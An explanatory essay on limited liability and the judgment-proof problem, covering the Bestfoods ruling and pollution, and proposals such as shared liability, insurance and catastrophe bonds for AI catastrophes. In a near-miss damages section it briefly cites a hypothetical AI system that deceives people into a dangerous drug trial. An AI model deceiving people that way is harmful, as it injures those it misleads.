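Shares in a company work like the call option described earlier. The strike price is what the company owes its lenders and the people it has injured. If a company has assets A, debts D and damages L, its shares are worth

max(A − D − L, 0)

which means A − D − L or zero, whichever is larger. Take a company with $100 million in assets and $40 million in debts. Its shares are worth $60 million if it harms nobody, $40 million if it owes $20 million in damages, and nothing if it owes $60 million. If it owes $600 million, they are still worth nothing.

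Borrowing therefore reduces what shareholders can lose to an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, point out that lenders with a claim on specific assets get paid before accident victims. If the $40 million came from such a lender, victims with a $600 million claim would share the other $60 million and receive 10 cents on the dollar.

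Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Lawyers call a person or company that can't pay its full liability judgment-proof.

Suppose a company with no debt has $100 million in assets and a 1% chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm. A safety system costing $2 million would halve the chance. It would prevent $5 million of harm on average, so society should want it. The owners compare what they would have left on average:

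without the system: 99% × 100 = $99 million

with the system: 99.5% × 98 = $97.5 million

They do better without it. If a court tripled the damages to $3 billion, neither figure would change, because the company would lose everything it had either way. Raising damages above a company's assets therefore does not change its behaviour.

The owners of a company worth more than about $400 million would install the system, even if the company could pay for less than half of the harm. In Shavell's model, companies with very few assets take no care, and above that level, care rises with assets. Shavell adds that a judgment-proof company may enter a business it should have stayed out of. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

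These calculations assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If reasonable care meant installing the system, the owners could spend $2 million and avoid liability. That would leave them $98 million for certain, which is still less than the $99 million they could expect without the system, but a company worth more than $200 million would now install it. A negligence rule therefore reduces the problem, provided that courts can tell what reasonable care is.

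Insurance could also help, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require companies to hold minimum assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe their customers' precautions and to weaken it when they can't. Either requirement may also keep out small companies that ought to operate.

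### What the Supreme Court decided

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980 after chemicals seeped from an old industrial landfill at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. The law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make the owners and operators of a toxic site pay for its cleanup, even after the site has closed. Cleanups of the sites on the EPA's priority list cost $43 million on average, and some cost far more. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from the chemical company Lyondell and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco, but both companies went bankrupt and the agency recovered only a fraction.

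When a subsidiary cannot pay, the EPA may look to its parent. In Bestfoods, the government sued CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, over waste from the plant of its defunct subsidiary Ott Chemical. The question was when a parent counts as an operator of its subsidiary's plant. Federal appeals courts, each of which covers a group of states known as a circuit, had given three different answers:

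| Test before 1998 | When a parent had to pay | Circuits | Share of plants in Akey and Appel's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to control | It had the power to control the subsidiary | 4th, 8th, 9th | 28.5% |
| Actual control | It took part in running the subsidiary | 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 11th | 22% |
| Veil-piercing | It had abused the legal separation between the companies, for example to commit fraud | 5th, 6th, 7th, 10th | 49.5% |

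The justices unanimously rejected the two broader tests and left two kinds of parent liability, which Cannon and Michaels (2003), in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*, call derivative and direct. A parent has derivative liability if a court "pierces the corporate veil", setting aside the legal separation between parent and subsidiary because the parent abused it. It has direct liability if it ran the polluting facility itself. The law firm Venable (1998) explained that this means managing or carrying out work connected with the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste.

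Under Bestfoods, a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it chooses the subsidiary's directors, approves its budget and supervises its finances. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) stressed that courts must look at the parent's dealings with the particular facility rather than with the subsidiary in general. The ruling gave a lot of protection to parents with plants in the seven circuits that had used a broader test, while parents in the other four already had most of it.

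### More pollution where parents had more protection

Akey and Appel used the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the ground, air and water. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. They compared the change in releases at plants in the seven affected circuits with the change at plants in the other four. They also controlled for anything that affected a whole parent company, or all users of a chemical, in a given year. In effect, they compared a company's plant in California with its plant in Texas, before and after the ruling.

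Ground pollution, the main target of Superfund cleanups, rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others, and by about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents. Independent plants in the same circuits showed no increase, so a local boom or a change in public attitudes is unlikely to explain the rise. Releases into air and water did not clearly change.

The plants did not measurably increase production or employment, so the extra pollution probably came from weaker precautions. Each year, plants report whether they took steps to reduce waste. After the ruling, the share reporting an improvement to their production process, such as modified equipment, fell by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, from an average of about 5%. Cheaper steps, such as better record keeping, did not become less common. Akey and Appel interpret this as lower investment in pollution control, although the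 data show only whether a plant made an improvement, not what it spent.

The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. That fits the theory, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Among listed parents, the effect was more than four times as large at companies already involved in a cleanup as at other companies, and about three times as large at companies closer to financial distress. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives gained most from a more volatile share price, which is an incentive similar to carried interest. But Akey and Appel urge caution about these comparisons because the affected and unaffected plants within each group also differed in other ways.

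The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries once a subsidiary's bankruptcy threatened them less. Investors apparently saw the benefit to parents. After the Supreme Court heard arguments in March 1998, shares in the more exposed parents gained roughly 1% relative to other parents' shares.

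### Did total pollution rise?

The main weakness of the pollution result is statistical. Akey and Appel studied the logarithm of each plant's releases, which keeps a few giant polluters from dominating the averages. Zero has no logarithm, and nearly 88% of the observations are zero, so they added one pound to every figure. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran one of the main calculations on the same data and reproduced its estimate of 0.047, with a standard error of 0.014. They then used Poisson regression, which models the average number of pounds directly, and got −0.050, with a standard error of 0.138. That estimate is compatible with anything from a 27% fall in pollution to a 25% rise.

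The two methods can disagree because the average logarithm depends on both how much plants pollute and how evenly. Suppose one plant releases 100 pounds and another 10,000, and then both release 5,050. The total is unchanged, but the average logarithm rises sharply because the small plant's percentage increase is much larger than the large plant's percentage decrease. Cohn and colleagues traced nearly all of the gap between their two estimates to differences in spread. The ruling may therefore have led many small polluters to release more without a detectable change in the total. Akey and Appel's "5% to 9%" expresses the change in the logarithm as a percentage of the logarithm's average value of 0.90, not as a percentage of pounds.

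Poisson regression is not necessarily the better method here. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) shows that Poisson regression can perform badly when data contain many zeros and the spread is uneven. Capponi and Qu suggest testing several methods on held-out data, but they did not reanalyse the Bestfoods data.

The fall in process improvements is better evidence because it involves no logarithm, but it has the weakness that plants in the affected circuits already reported such improvements more often than the others in 1997, at 7.7% against 6.1%. Broader liability may have been making their parent companies more careful, as the theory predicts, or those plants may have had more pollution left to cut.

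To check whether parents had only moved pollution from one plant to another, Akey and Appel combined each parent's plants and still found an increase. The effect also remained when they left out any one circuit, and the two groups had followed similar trends before the ruling. Overall, the evidence that protected parents took fewer precautions is fairly good, but the evidence that total pollution rose is weak.

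More recent research on chemical companies supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence of causation. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. Companies with dirtier businesses have more reason to add layers, so the layers may not have caused the higher emissions.

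### Should shareholders pay the rest?

Limited liability has survived because it makes shares easier to own and trade. Without it, a pension fund with shares in a thousand companies could be held responsible for all the unpaid damages of any one of them. The fund would have to watch every company closely or own shares in far fewer. It would also have to watch the other shareholders, since it would pay more if they turned out to be poor. A rich buyer could lose more on a share than a poor one, so buyers could not easily agree on a price.

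Limited liability lets investors diversify cheaply and trade shares with strangers, so companies can raise money for large, risky projects from people who know little about them. Many of these benefits disappear when the shareholder is a parent company, as the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1985. A parent usually watches its subsidiary closely anyway and rarely sells its shares to strangers.

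Hansmann and Kraakman proposed a compromise for accident victims, in which each shareholder would owe a proportionate part of whatever the company could not pay. In the earlier example, a company with $1 billion in assets does $5 billion of harm. An investor with 2% of the shares would owe 2% of the $4 billion shortfall, or $80 million, regardless of how rich the other shareholders were. Shareholders would not need to monitor one another's wealth, and the main obstacle to a common share price would be removed.

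The share price would also reflect the danger in advance. A 1% chance of a $4 billion shortfall would cost shareholders $40 million on average, so managers would have a reason to spend up to that much to prevent it. Lenders would still have no claim on shareholders, because they can charge more interest or refuse to lend, while someone who lives beside a chemical plant has no chance to bargain.

Hansmann and Kraakman describe companies that organized themselves to avoid paying for accidents. Tobacco and hazardous waste companies had put dangerous businesses into separate subsidiaries. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude. Owners can also close a company before a slow-developing harm is discovered. State law commonly lets victims pursue former shareholders for only three to five years after a company dissolves, but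 some cancers take decades to appear.

Hansmann and Kraakman challenged defenders of limited liability to justify it, and in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* they name two scholars who responded. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that state courts would lack authority over many out-of-state shareholders, although Congress could create a workable federal rule. Joseph Grundfest argued that investors beyond the reach of American courts would buy the shares of hazardous companies, so unlimited liability would change who owned those companies more than how they behaved.

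LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes instead to hold liable whoever controlled the company when it did wrong, even if that person owned no shares. Victims could usually bring a single lawsuit instead of thousands. A venture fund with 2% of the shares and no control would owe $80 million under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule and nothing under LoPucki's.

Other defenders of limited liability doubt that there are many uncompensated victims. The Superfund bankruptcies are part of the answer to them, though in those cases the government was left with the bill. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that the choice between their rule and the present one depends on facts that are hard to establish. Their rule looks better in theory, but nobody knows how much investment it would discourage or how many shareholders would pay.

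### From parent companies to venture funds

Akey and Appel counted a company as a parent only if it owned at least half of the voting shares. Such an owner can appoint the subsidiary's directors and refuse to pay for new pollution controls. A venture firm with less than 5% of Anthropic can do neither on its own. The study is therefore good evidence that owners can make a company they control more willing to take risks, but much weaker evidence about owners who can only advise or threaten not to invest again.

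A venture fund also knows less about its companies' precautions than a chemical company can learn about those at a plant it owns. The chemical company can find out what a filter costs and what would happen without it. A venture partner with a dozen companies to follow sees mostly summaries and may not know that a precaution exists, which makes a deliberate decision to drop it less likely. The partner could still demand a deadline or a budget that leads managers to drop it.

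The law protects venture funds from liability more securely than it protected parent companies before the Bestfoods ruling in 1998. Venture investors usually do things the Supreme Court treated as normal oversight in that case, such as choosing directors and approving budgets. But every ordinary shareholder has limited liability, so it cannot by itself explain why a venture-backed company would be less careful than any other. The explanation would have to include something particular to venture funds, such as their need for very large wins.

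The theory applies more directly to the start-up itself, whoever owns it. Most of a start-up's value often comes from expected future profits, which its owners would also lose in a disaster. So a company with $50 million in the bank and a $1 billion valuation may take as much care as one with $1 billion in factories, but victims could collect much less from it.

Pollution also differs from a nuclear or AI catastrophe in how often it happens. Thousands of industrial plants release chemicals every year, so researchers can detect a small change in precautions. Disasters are too rare for that, and the size of the response to Bestfoods does not show how much more likely a disaster becomes when owners have less to lose.

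Even under a rule of proportionate liability, victims might recover little from a venture fund. The fund would owe the $80 million in the earlier example, but it may already have sold its other companies and paid out the proceeds. The pension funds that invested in it also have limited liability, so unless the rule applied to them too, victims could collect only what was left in the fund.

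## A proposal to make frontier AI firms jointly liable for catastrophes

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposed that if a developer of the most capable AI systems caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other such developers, rather than its shareholders, would have to cover the remainder. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, took the idea from state insurance guaranty associations. When an insurance company fails, the other insurers in that state contribute money to pay its customers' claims.

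Victims would then have more money to claim, and each developer would have a financial reason to care how its rivals behave. The scheme would matter only for disasters too large for one company to pay for. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage, which a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing, could probably raise by selling shares. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no company could pay.

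### When the others would pay, and how much

Under the simplest trigger, exhaustion, the other developers owe nothing until the one that caused the harm has run out of money. But Friedman sees reasons to save some developers from bankruptcy. A bankrupt company might have been close to an important safety discovery, and its staff and technology could end up with a less careful owner or a foreign competitor. The law could instead make the others pay once damages passed a fixed sum or a set percentage of what the company could afford, or let a government agency decide.

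If rivals had to start paying earlier, the company would keep some assets after a disaster, which would weaken its incentive to prevent one. Friedman suggests making the company repay the rivals' money over time, as a loan, and barring it from government grants and legal safe harbours.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses similar formulas to set what banks pay for deposit insurance. Suppose a developer causes $2 trillion of harm but can pay only $1 trillion, and the formula splits the rest among four rivals in the ratio 4:3:2:1. The rivals would owe $400 billion, $300 billion, $200 billion and $100 billion.

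The inputs Friedman mentions mostly measure size, though, so a developer could lower its share by training smaller models but not by testing them better, unless the formula also counted something like audit results.

### A loss ten times the size of the company

Take a developer worth $1 trillion whose next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. A $20 billion precaution would halve that chance. On average, it would save

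society: 0.5% × $10 trillion = $50 billion

the developer: 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion

Society should want the precaution, but the developer declines it because it would be $15 billion worse off. The developer is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay damages for the other $9 trillion of harm, so it leaves that harm out of its calculation.

If four rivals of the same size were liable for the remaining $9 trillion, a catastrophe would bankrupt all five companies, because the rivals have only $4 trillion between them. Victims would collect up to $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, though probably much less, because the companies' shares would be worth little by then. The precaution would now save each rival $5 billion on average. With the developer's own $5 billion, the total saving would be $25 billion, more than the precaution costs.

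The developer still saves only $5 billion itself, so its rivals would have to pressure or pay it. They could offer the $15 billion it needs and still save more than they paid. But each rival would prefer to let the others pay. If one refused to contribute, the other three would save exactly the $15 billion they had to pay, and if two refused, the deal would fail.

A mutual promise could work better than a payment. If all five developers pose the same danger and need the same precaution, each could agree to take it provided the others did too. Each would spend $20 billion and save $25 billion, because its own model and the other four would all be less likely to ruin it. Without joint liability, the same agreement would save each company only $5 billion.

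The scheme still leaves out half of the harm. If the precaution cost $30 billion, it would be worthwhile for society but not for the five companies. For a loss this large, the risk formula also gives most rivals no financial incentive to reduce their share slightly, because a rival would have money left only if its share of the $9 trillion were below one-ninth.

The $20 billion figure also assumes that the catastrophe would hurt the rivals only through joint liability. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, compares such a disaster to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which helped turn the public against the whole nuclear industry. If a public backlash alone would cost each rival 60% of its value, the precaution would already save the rivals $12 billion, and joint liability would add only $8 billion.

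Joint liability also applies only if a court first holds the developer liable. If courts did so only half the time, the five companies would save $12.5 billion on average and would not take the precaution. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be.

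### Rivals as watchdogs

Joint liability wouldn't by itself give a company the right to inspect its competitors, but Friedman expects developers to create that right by contract, through agreements on safety practices and outside audits. They might also share tools for detecting and correcting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Currently, a company that invents such a tool earns little from it because others can copy it, but under joint liability it would gain from giving the tool away.

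Nuclear power offers the best precedent. Insurers rate and inspect American nuclear plants, and one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual, owned by its customers. Critical safety incidents fell more than tenfold, and Trout credits insurers with much of the decline. But federal regulators also tightened their rules after 1974, so it is hard to tell how much insurance contributed. Plant operators also have less to hide from one another than AI developers do, because they seldom compete over secret designs.

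Rivals may also demand too many precautions, because they don't pay for them. Suppose a precaution cost $60 billion and saved society $50 billion. It would not be worth taking, but the four rivals would save $20 billion if the developer took it, and they would also gain if the expense slowed the developer down.

Companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices or set standards that newcomers can't afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under current antitrust law but favors an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A broad exemption would make real collusion harder to challenge, so Congress would need to limit it to agreements that regulators could review.

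The large developers might have good reason to fear newcomers. A newcomer worth $5 billion would save an expected $25 million by halving a 1% chance of ruin, so it would not spend $100 million on a precaution that did this. If its model caused the same $10 trillion catastrophe, the larger companies would owe nearly all the damages that anyone could collect. They could respond by helping the newcomer with safety or trying to drive it out of the market.

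The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposes making defendants pay for one another's faults. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* warns that heavy legal risks could create a "liability cartel" of companies rich enough to survive them. The firm invests in start-ups that would benefit from lighter rules, but its objection is a strong argument against Friedman's scheme, which would charge companies that had done nothing wrong.

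Joint liability might also make developers careless, since others would share the cost of their mistakes. This effect is small if rivals pay only after the responsible developer's assets are exhausted, because that developer would still lose everything first. It would have slightly less to protect, since the other four developers would together have about a 4% chance of bankrupting it anyway. Its own saving from the precaution would therefore fall from $5 billion to $4.8 billion. If rivals instead had to pay once damages passed $500 billion, the saving would fall by about half unless the developer later had to repay them. Friedman adds that today's law also tempts developers to be careless, with the public paying instead of rivals.

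### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

A law could require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. If an insurer could cover the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 billion without the precaution and $50 billion with it. The developer would gladly spend $20 billion to save $50 billion. No insurer has that much money, however. The precaution would have to lower the premium by at least $15 billion to change the developer's decision, which would require $3 trillion of cover:

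0.5% × $3 trillion = $15 billion

Existing insurance for technological disasters is far smaller. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident. The owners of all American reactors then share the next $13 billion or so, with the government as a backstop (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*). The reactor owners' layer is a working version of Friedman's idea, but $3 trillion is more than 200 times the two private layers combined. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030. With a $10 billion policy, taking the precaution would cut the developer's premium by only $50 million.

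Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that skips basic precautions. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favours requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a mutual. He would not let them meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive is not independent enough to restrain the company. Trout now works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, so he has a professional interest in the idea. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

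A mutual would have the same limited pool of money as Friedman's scheme, but it would collect premiums before a disaster and could inspect its members. It would also have to set those premiums without any past AI catastrophes to base them on. Trout points out that nuclear insurers once estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, while the estimate in a government report was one per 20,000 years. The insurers' accuracy is encouraging, but reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do.

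In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) also wants compulsory insurance but accepts that it works only for losses an insurer can pay. The insurer is judgment-proof too for anything larger, so it has no reason to charge for that risk. Weil argues that many of the same precautions, such as stronger security and closer monitoring, reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. That may well be true of cheap precautions, but an insurer that could lose at most $10 billion would not insist on a precaution that cost $20 billion.

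In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose raising money from financial markets through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a trust, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes toward the damages. The trigger might be a court judgment, a measurable event or a set level of losses across the industry. A developer with better safety ratings would pay investors less.

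Reti and Weil assume that investors lose 2% a year on average and want four to six times that on top for taking the risk, so the developer pays 10% to 14% of the bond's principal a year. Five developers that each spent $10 million a year could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. The market might later reach $3 billion to $5 billion. Even $5 billion is only 0.05% of the loss in the example, so the bonds would barely affect a developer's decision about a $20 billion precaution.

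The public might learn something about the danger from the bonds, since investors would demand higher returns if they thought a disaster likely. But Trout and colleagues note that developers know far more about their systems than bond buyers do, so somebody would still have to assess the risk. In a disaster, buyers would also lose money on the bonds just as their shares in AI companies fell, which makes these bonds less attractive than ones that cover hurricanes.

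### Damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes to make developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Weil imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a dangerous drug trial. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. If the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it adds $2 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for that harm.

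The same method would produce a $100 billion award in the main example, which is 1% of $10 trillion. How much this deters the developer depends on the chance of a smaller, revealing accident. Suppose that chance is 10% and the precaution halves it. The developer would save $5 billion in expected awards on top of the $5 billion it already saves, and would still refuse to spend $20 billion on the precaution. It would break even if the award were $300 billion. If the chance of a revealing accident were below 3%, even an award that took the entire company would be too small to justify the precaution.

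Weil's plan would require changes in the law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In the drug trial, the award would be 200 times the compensation. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty and know less, because they have to decide before anything has gone wrong.

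Developers could also prevent the accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe without preventing the catastrophe itself. Weil acknowledges this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and says that damages should depend heavily on how closely the accidents and the catastrophe are linked. A company might also avoid looking for dangers because its findings could later be used against it in court. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability partly "perverse" because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he calls for regulation before harm occurs.

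### Rules and fees in advance

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, also favour regulation for disasters that would cost more than a company is worth. In the example, the government could order the developer to take the precaution. The company's wealth would not matter, as long as the penalty for refusing exceeded $15 billion or officials could block the model's release.

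The government would have to know which precaution to order. Weil argues that developers understand their systems better than officials do, and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A rule can require a known safeguard, but it gives companies little reason to invent a better one. This is a good argument for keeping liability alongside regulation, but a weaker one for relying on liability alone when a company can pay only a tenth of the damages.

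*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would cover developers' liability in exchange for risk-based fees. A fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 billion without the precaution and $50 billion with it, so the developer would take the precaution. The government would base the fees on a survey of experts, using a payment method meant to encourage honest answers. But experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more.

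The table shows how each remedy would affect the precaution in the example.

| Remedy | Average saving from the $20 billion precaution | Does the developer take it? | Who could lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $5 billion | No | The developer |
| Shared liability | $25 billion for five companies | Only if they cooperate | All five developers |
| $10 billion insurance policy | $5.05 billion | No | The developer and its insurer |
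| $500 million catastrophe bond | Just over $5 billion | No | The developer and bond buyers |
| $300 billion award after a near miss | $20 billion | Break-even | The developer |
| Government fee equal to expected harm | $50 billion | Yes | The developer and taxpayers |
| Direct order | $5 billion | Yes, if the penalty is over $15 billion | The developer |

### If no court is left

Shared liability would collect nothing after a catastrophe that left no working courts or nobody alive to sue. It would also do little to deter such a catastrophe, because the five developers would lose everything in it with or without the law. The scheme is most useful for disasters that are too large for one company to pay for but small enough for courts and the rest of the industry to survive.

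Premiums, government fees and damages for near misses don't have this weakness, because developers pay them before a catastrophe. But a premium reflects only what the insurer expects to pay, so an insurer that expected no claims after a collapse would charge nothing for that risk. A government fee or a near-miss award could include the full harm if officials or juries had a reasonable estimate of it.

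### What investors would stand to lose

None of these remedies would make venture investors pay damages themselves. Investors would lose money only through a fall in the value of their shares. Compulsory insurance could affect them a little earlier. Weil notes that a developer without affordable cover might have to persuade its investors to provide enough money for it to self-insure, which would put more of their money at risk.

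Shared liability would give investors a reason to care about companies they don't own. If a developer had four rivals that each had a 1% chance of causing a ruinous disaster, its shares would lose roughly 4% of their value, or $40 billion. Joint liability could also lead the many investors who own shares in several developers to support caution, if they had enough influence to matter. Someone with 1% of each of the five companies would pay $200 million toward the precaution and save $250 million on average. Under today's law, the same investor would save only $50 million and would prefer that the developer skip the precaution.

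Investors would also suffer in a catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz says its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe practices led to a public backlash and the AI market collapsed. That gives it a reason to prevent scandals and accidents that would hurt its holdings.

Suppose a venture fund owns 2% of the developer in the example. Skipping the precaution is worth $15 billion to the company's owners, so the fund gains $300 million. The manager's 20% share of that is $60 million, of which one partner might receive $6 million. If the catastrophe destroyed 2% of everyone's wealth, a partner with $1 billion would lose $20 million. Skipping the precaution raises the chance of that loss by half a percentage point, which costs the partner $100,000 on average, or one-sixtieth of the $6 million gain.

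A large pension fund would favor taking the precaution, but it has no say in the developer's plans. With $500 billion spread across the economy, the fund would lose $10 billion in the catastrophe, so the precaution would save it $50 million on average. If it also owned 0.1% of the developer through venture funds, it would gain at most $15 million from skipping the precaution.

A risk of human extinction would concern the partner more. If the partner valued survival at $1 billion, an extra half percentage point of risk would count as a $5 million loss, nearly as much as the $6 million gain. Self-preservation could therefore restrain the partner, though it doesn't account for the lives of about eight billion other people. It would also restrain only investors who believe the danger is real and think their choices affect it. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying that fear of the technology had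 slowed his work on robots and AI until he decided it would arrive whether he took part or not.

### What American law requires now

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes similar duties in all three. Developers must publish a safety plan, issue transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

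These laws cover nearly every major developer, because they apply to any company whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the penalties are small compared with the $15 billion that the developer in the example gains by skipping the precaution. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the maximum in New York and Illinois as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law gives victims no new right to sue, though they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. None of the three states requires developers to insure against a catastrophe or set money aside for one, and none makes their investors pay.

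Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. The first row of the table shows the outcome under existing law for a loss ten times the size of the company. Some states have considered reducing developers' liability. A failed California bill would have shielded developers that met the standards of a state-approved private organisation, and Connecticut has started a pilot programme in which similar certification would help a company defend itself in court.

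The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would go much further than existing laws. It covers disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove negligence. They could demand the full damages from any frontier developer that helped build the model involved, including the maker of an earlier model it was based on. Unlike Friedman's scheme, the bill would not charge rivals that had no part in the model, so in the example victims would still collect at most $1 trillion.

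The bill exempts passive investors and lenders. An investor would be liable only if it had day-to-day authority over how the developer built, tested or released its models. A venture partner who sat on the board and approved the budget would not be liable.

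## Lightspeed's continuation fund and the ten-year limit

A venture fund that sells its shares before a disaster loses nothing when the disaster comes. Critics therefore argue that the ten-year limit on most funds encourages investors to hurry and to ignore harm that might come later. In 2026 Lightspeed, which led Anthropic's March 2025 financing round, set out to keep its stake in another AI company, OpenAI, for longer.

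### A seller that also manages the buyer

*Lightspeed's continuation fund* (Dina, 2026) reported in August, citing Bloomberg, that Lightspeed was seeking about $600 million for a deal it called Project Mercury. Two Lightspeed funds, Select V and Opportunity II, and a separate account the firm manages would sell OpenAI shares and several other holdings to a continuation fund. A manager sets up this kind of fund to buy holdings from one of its older funds. Coller Capital, which specializes in second-hand stakes in private funds and companies, would lead the group supplying the cash. Investors in the old funds could take the money or move their share into the new fund. The continuation fund would also buy Anthropic shares, as a new purchase rather than a transfer.

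OpenAI had no stock market price, so the parties had to agree on one. The obvious reference was its March financing round, which valued it at $852 billion, but estimates of a private company's value can differ widely. PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was trying to persuade investors it was worth $1.43 trillion, while PitchBook's own estimate was closer to $1 trillion. If the old funds' shares were worth $300 million at the March valuation, they would be worth $352 million at PitchBook's figure and $504 million at OpenAI's, leaving aside dilution. If either higher valuation were right, an old investor who took cash at the March price would lose the difference to the new fund's investors. If the price were too high, the new fund's investors would overpay the old investors who sold.

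Lightspeed acts for both the buyers and the sellers, and its own pay gives it reasons to want both a high price and a low one. A high price increases its share of the old funds' profits and the amount it can charge fees on in the new fund. A low price makes it easier for the new fund to show a profit. Dina regards Coller as the check on the price, since it has its own investors and no reason to overpay. That protects the buyers from a price that is too high, but not the sellers from one that is too low.

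Abuzov, Gornall and colleagues (2025), in *Selling to Yourself*, collected data on 472 continuation funds, mostly in buyouts rather than venture capital. A committee of the old fund's investors typically has to approve the sale, though its members may not represent everyone. The committee can refuse, as investors in the venture firm Shasta did. If it approves, investors get about three months on average to decide whether to move into the new fund, and only about 6% do. Some of the rest may lack the time or staff to evaluate the offer.

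The ten-year limit is not an obvious reason for the Lightspeed deal. In Abuzov and colleagues' data, the selling fund starts an average of 8.6 years before the continuation fund. Lightspeed finished raising Select VI and Opportunity III, the successors to the two selling funds, only in December 2025, so the selling funds are probably years from their end. Newcomer's *Big VCs raise billions in fresh capital* describes the successors as funds for fast-growing and later-stage companies, which should reach an exit in less than ten years. Lightspeed may have wanted to return some cash while keeping shares it expected to rise.

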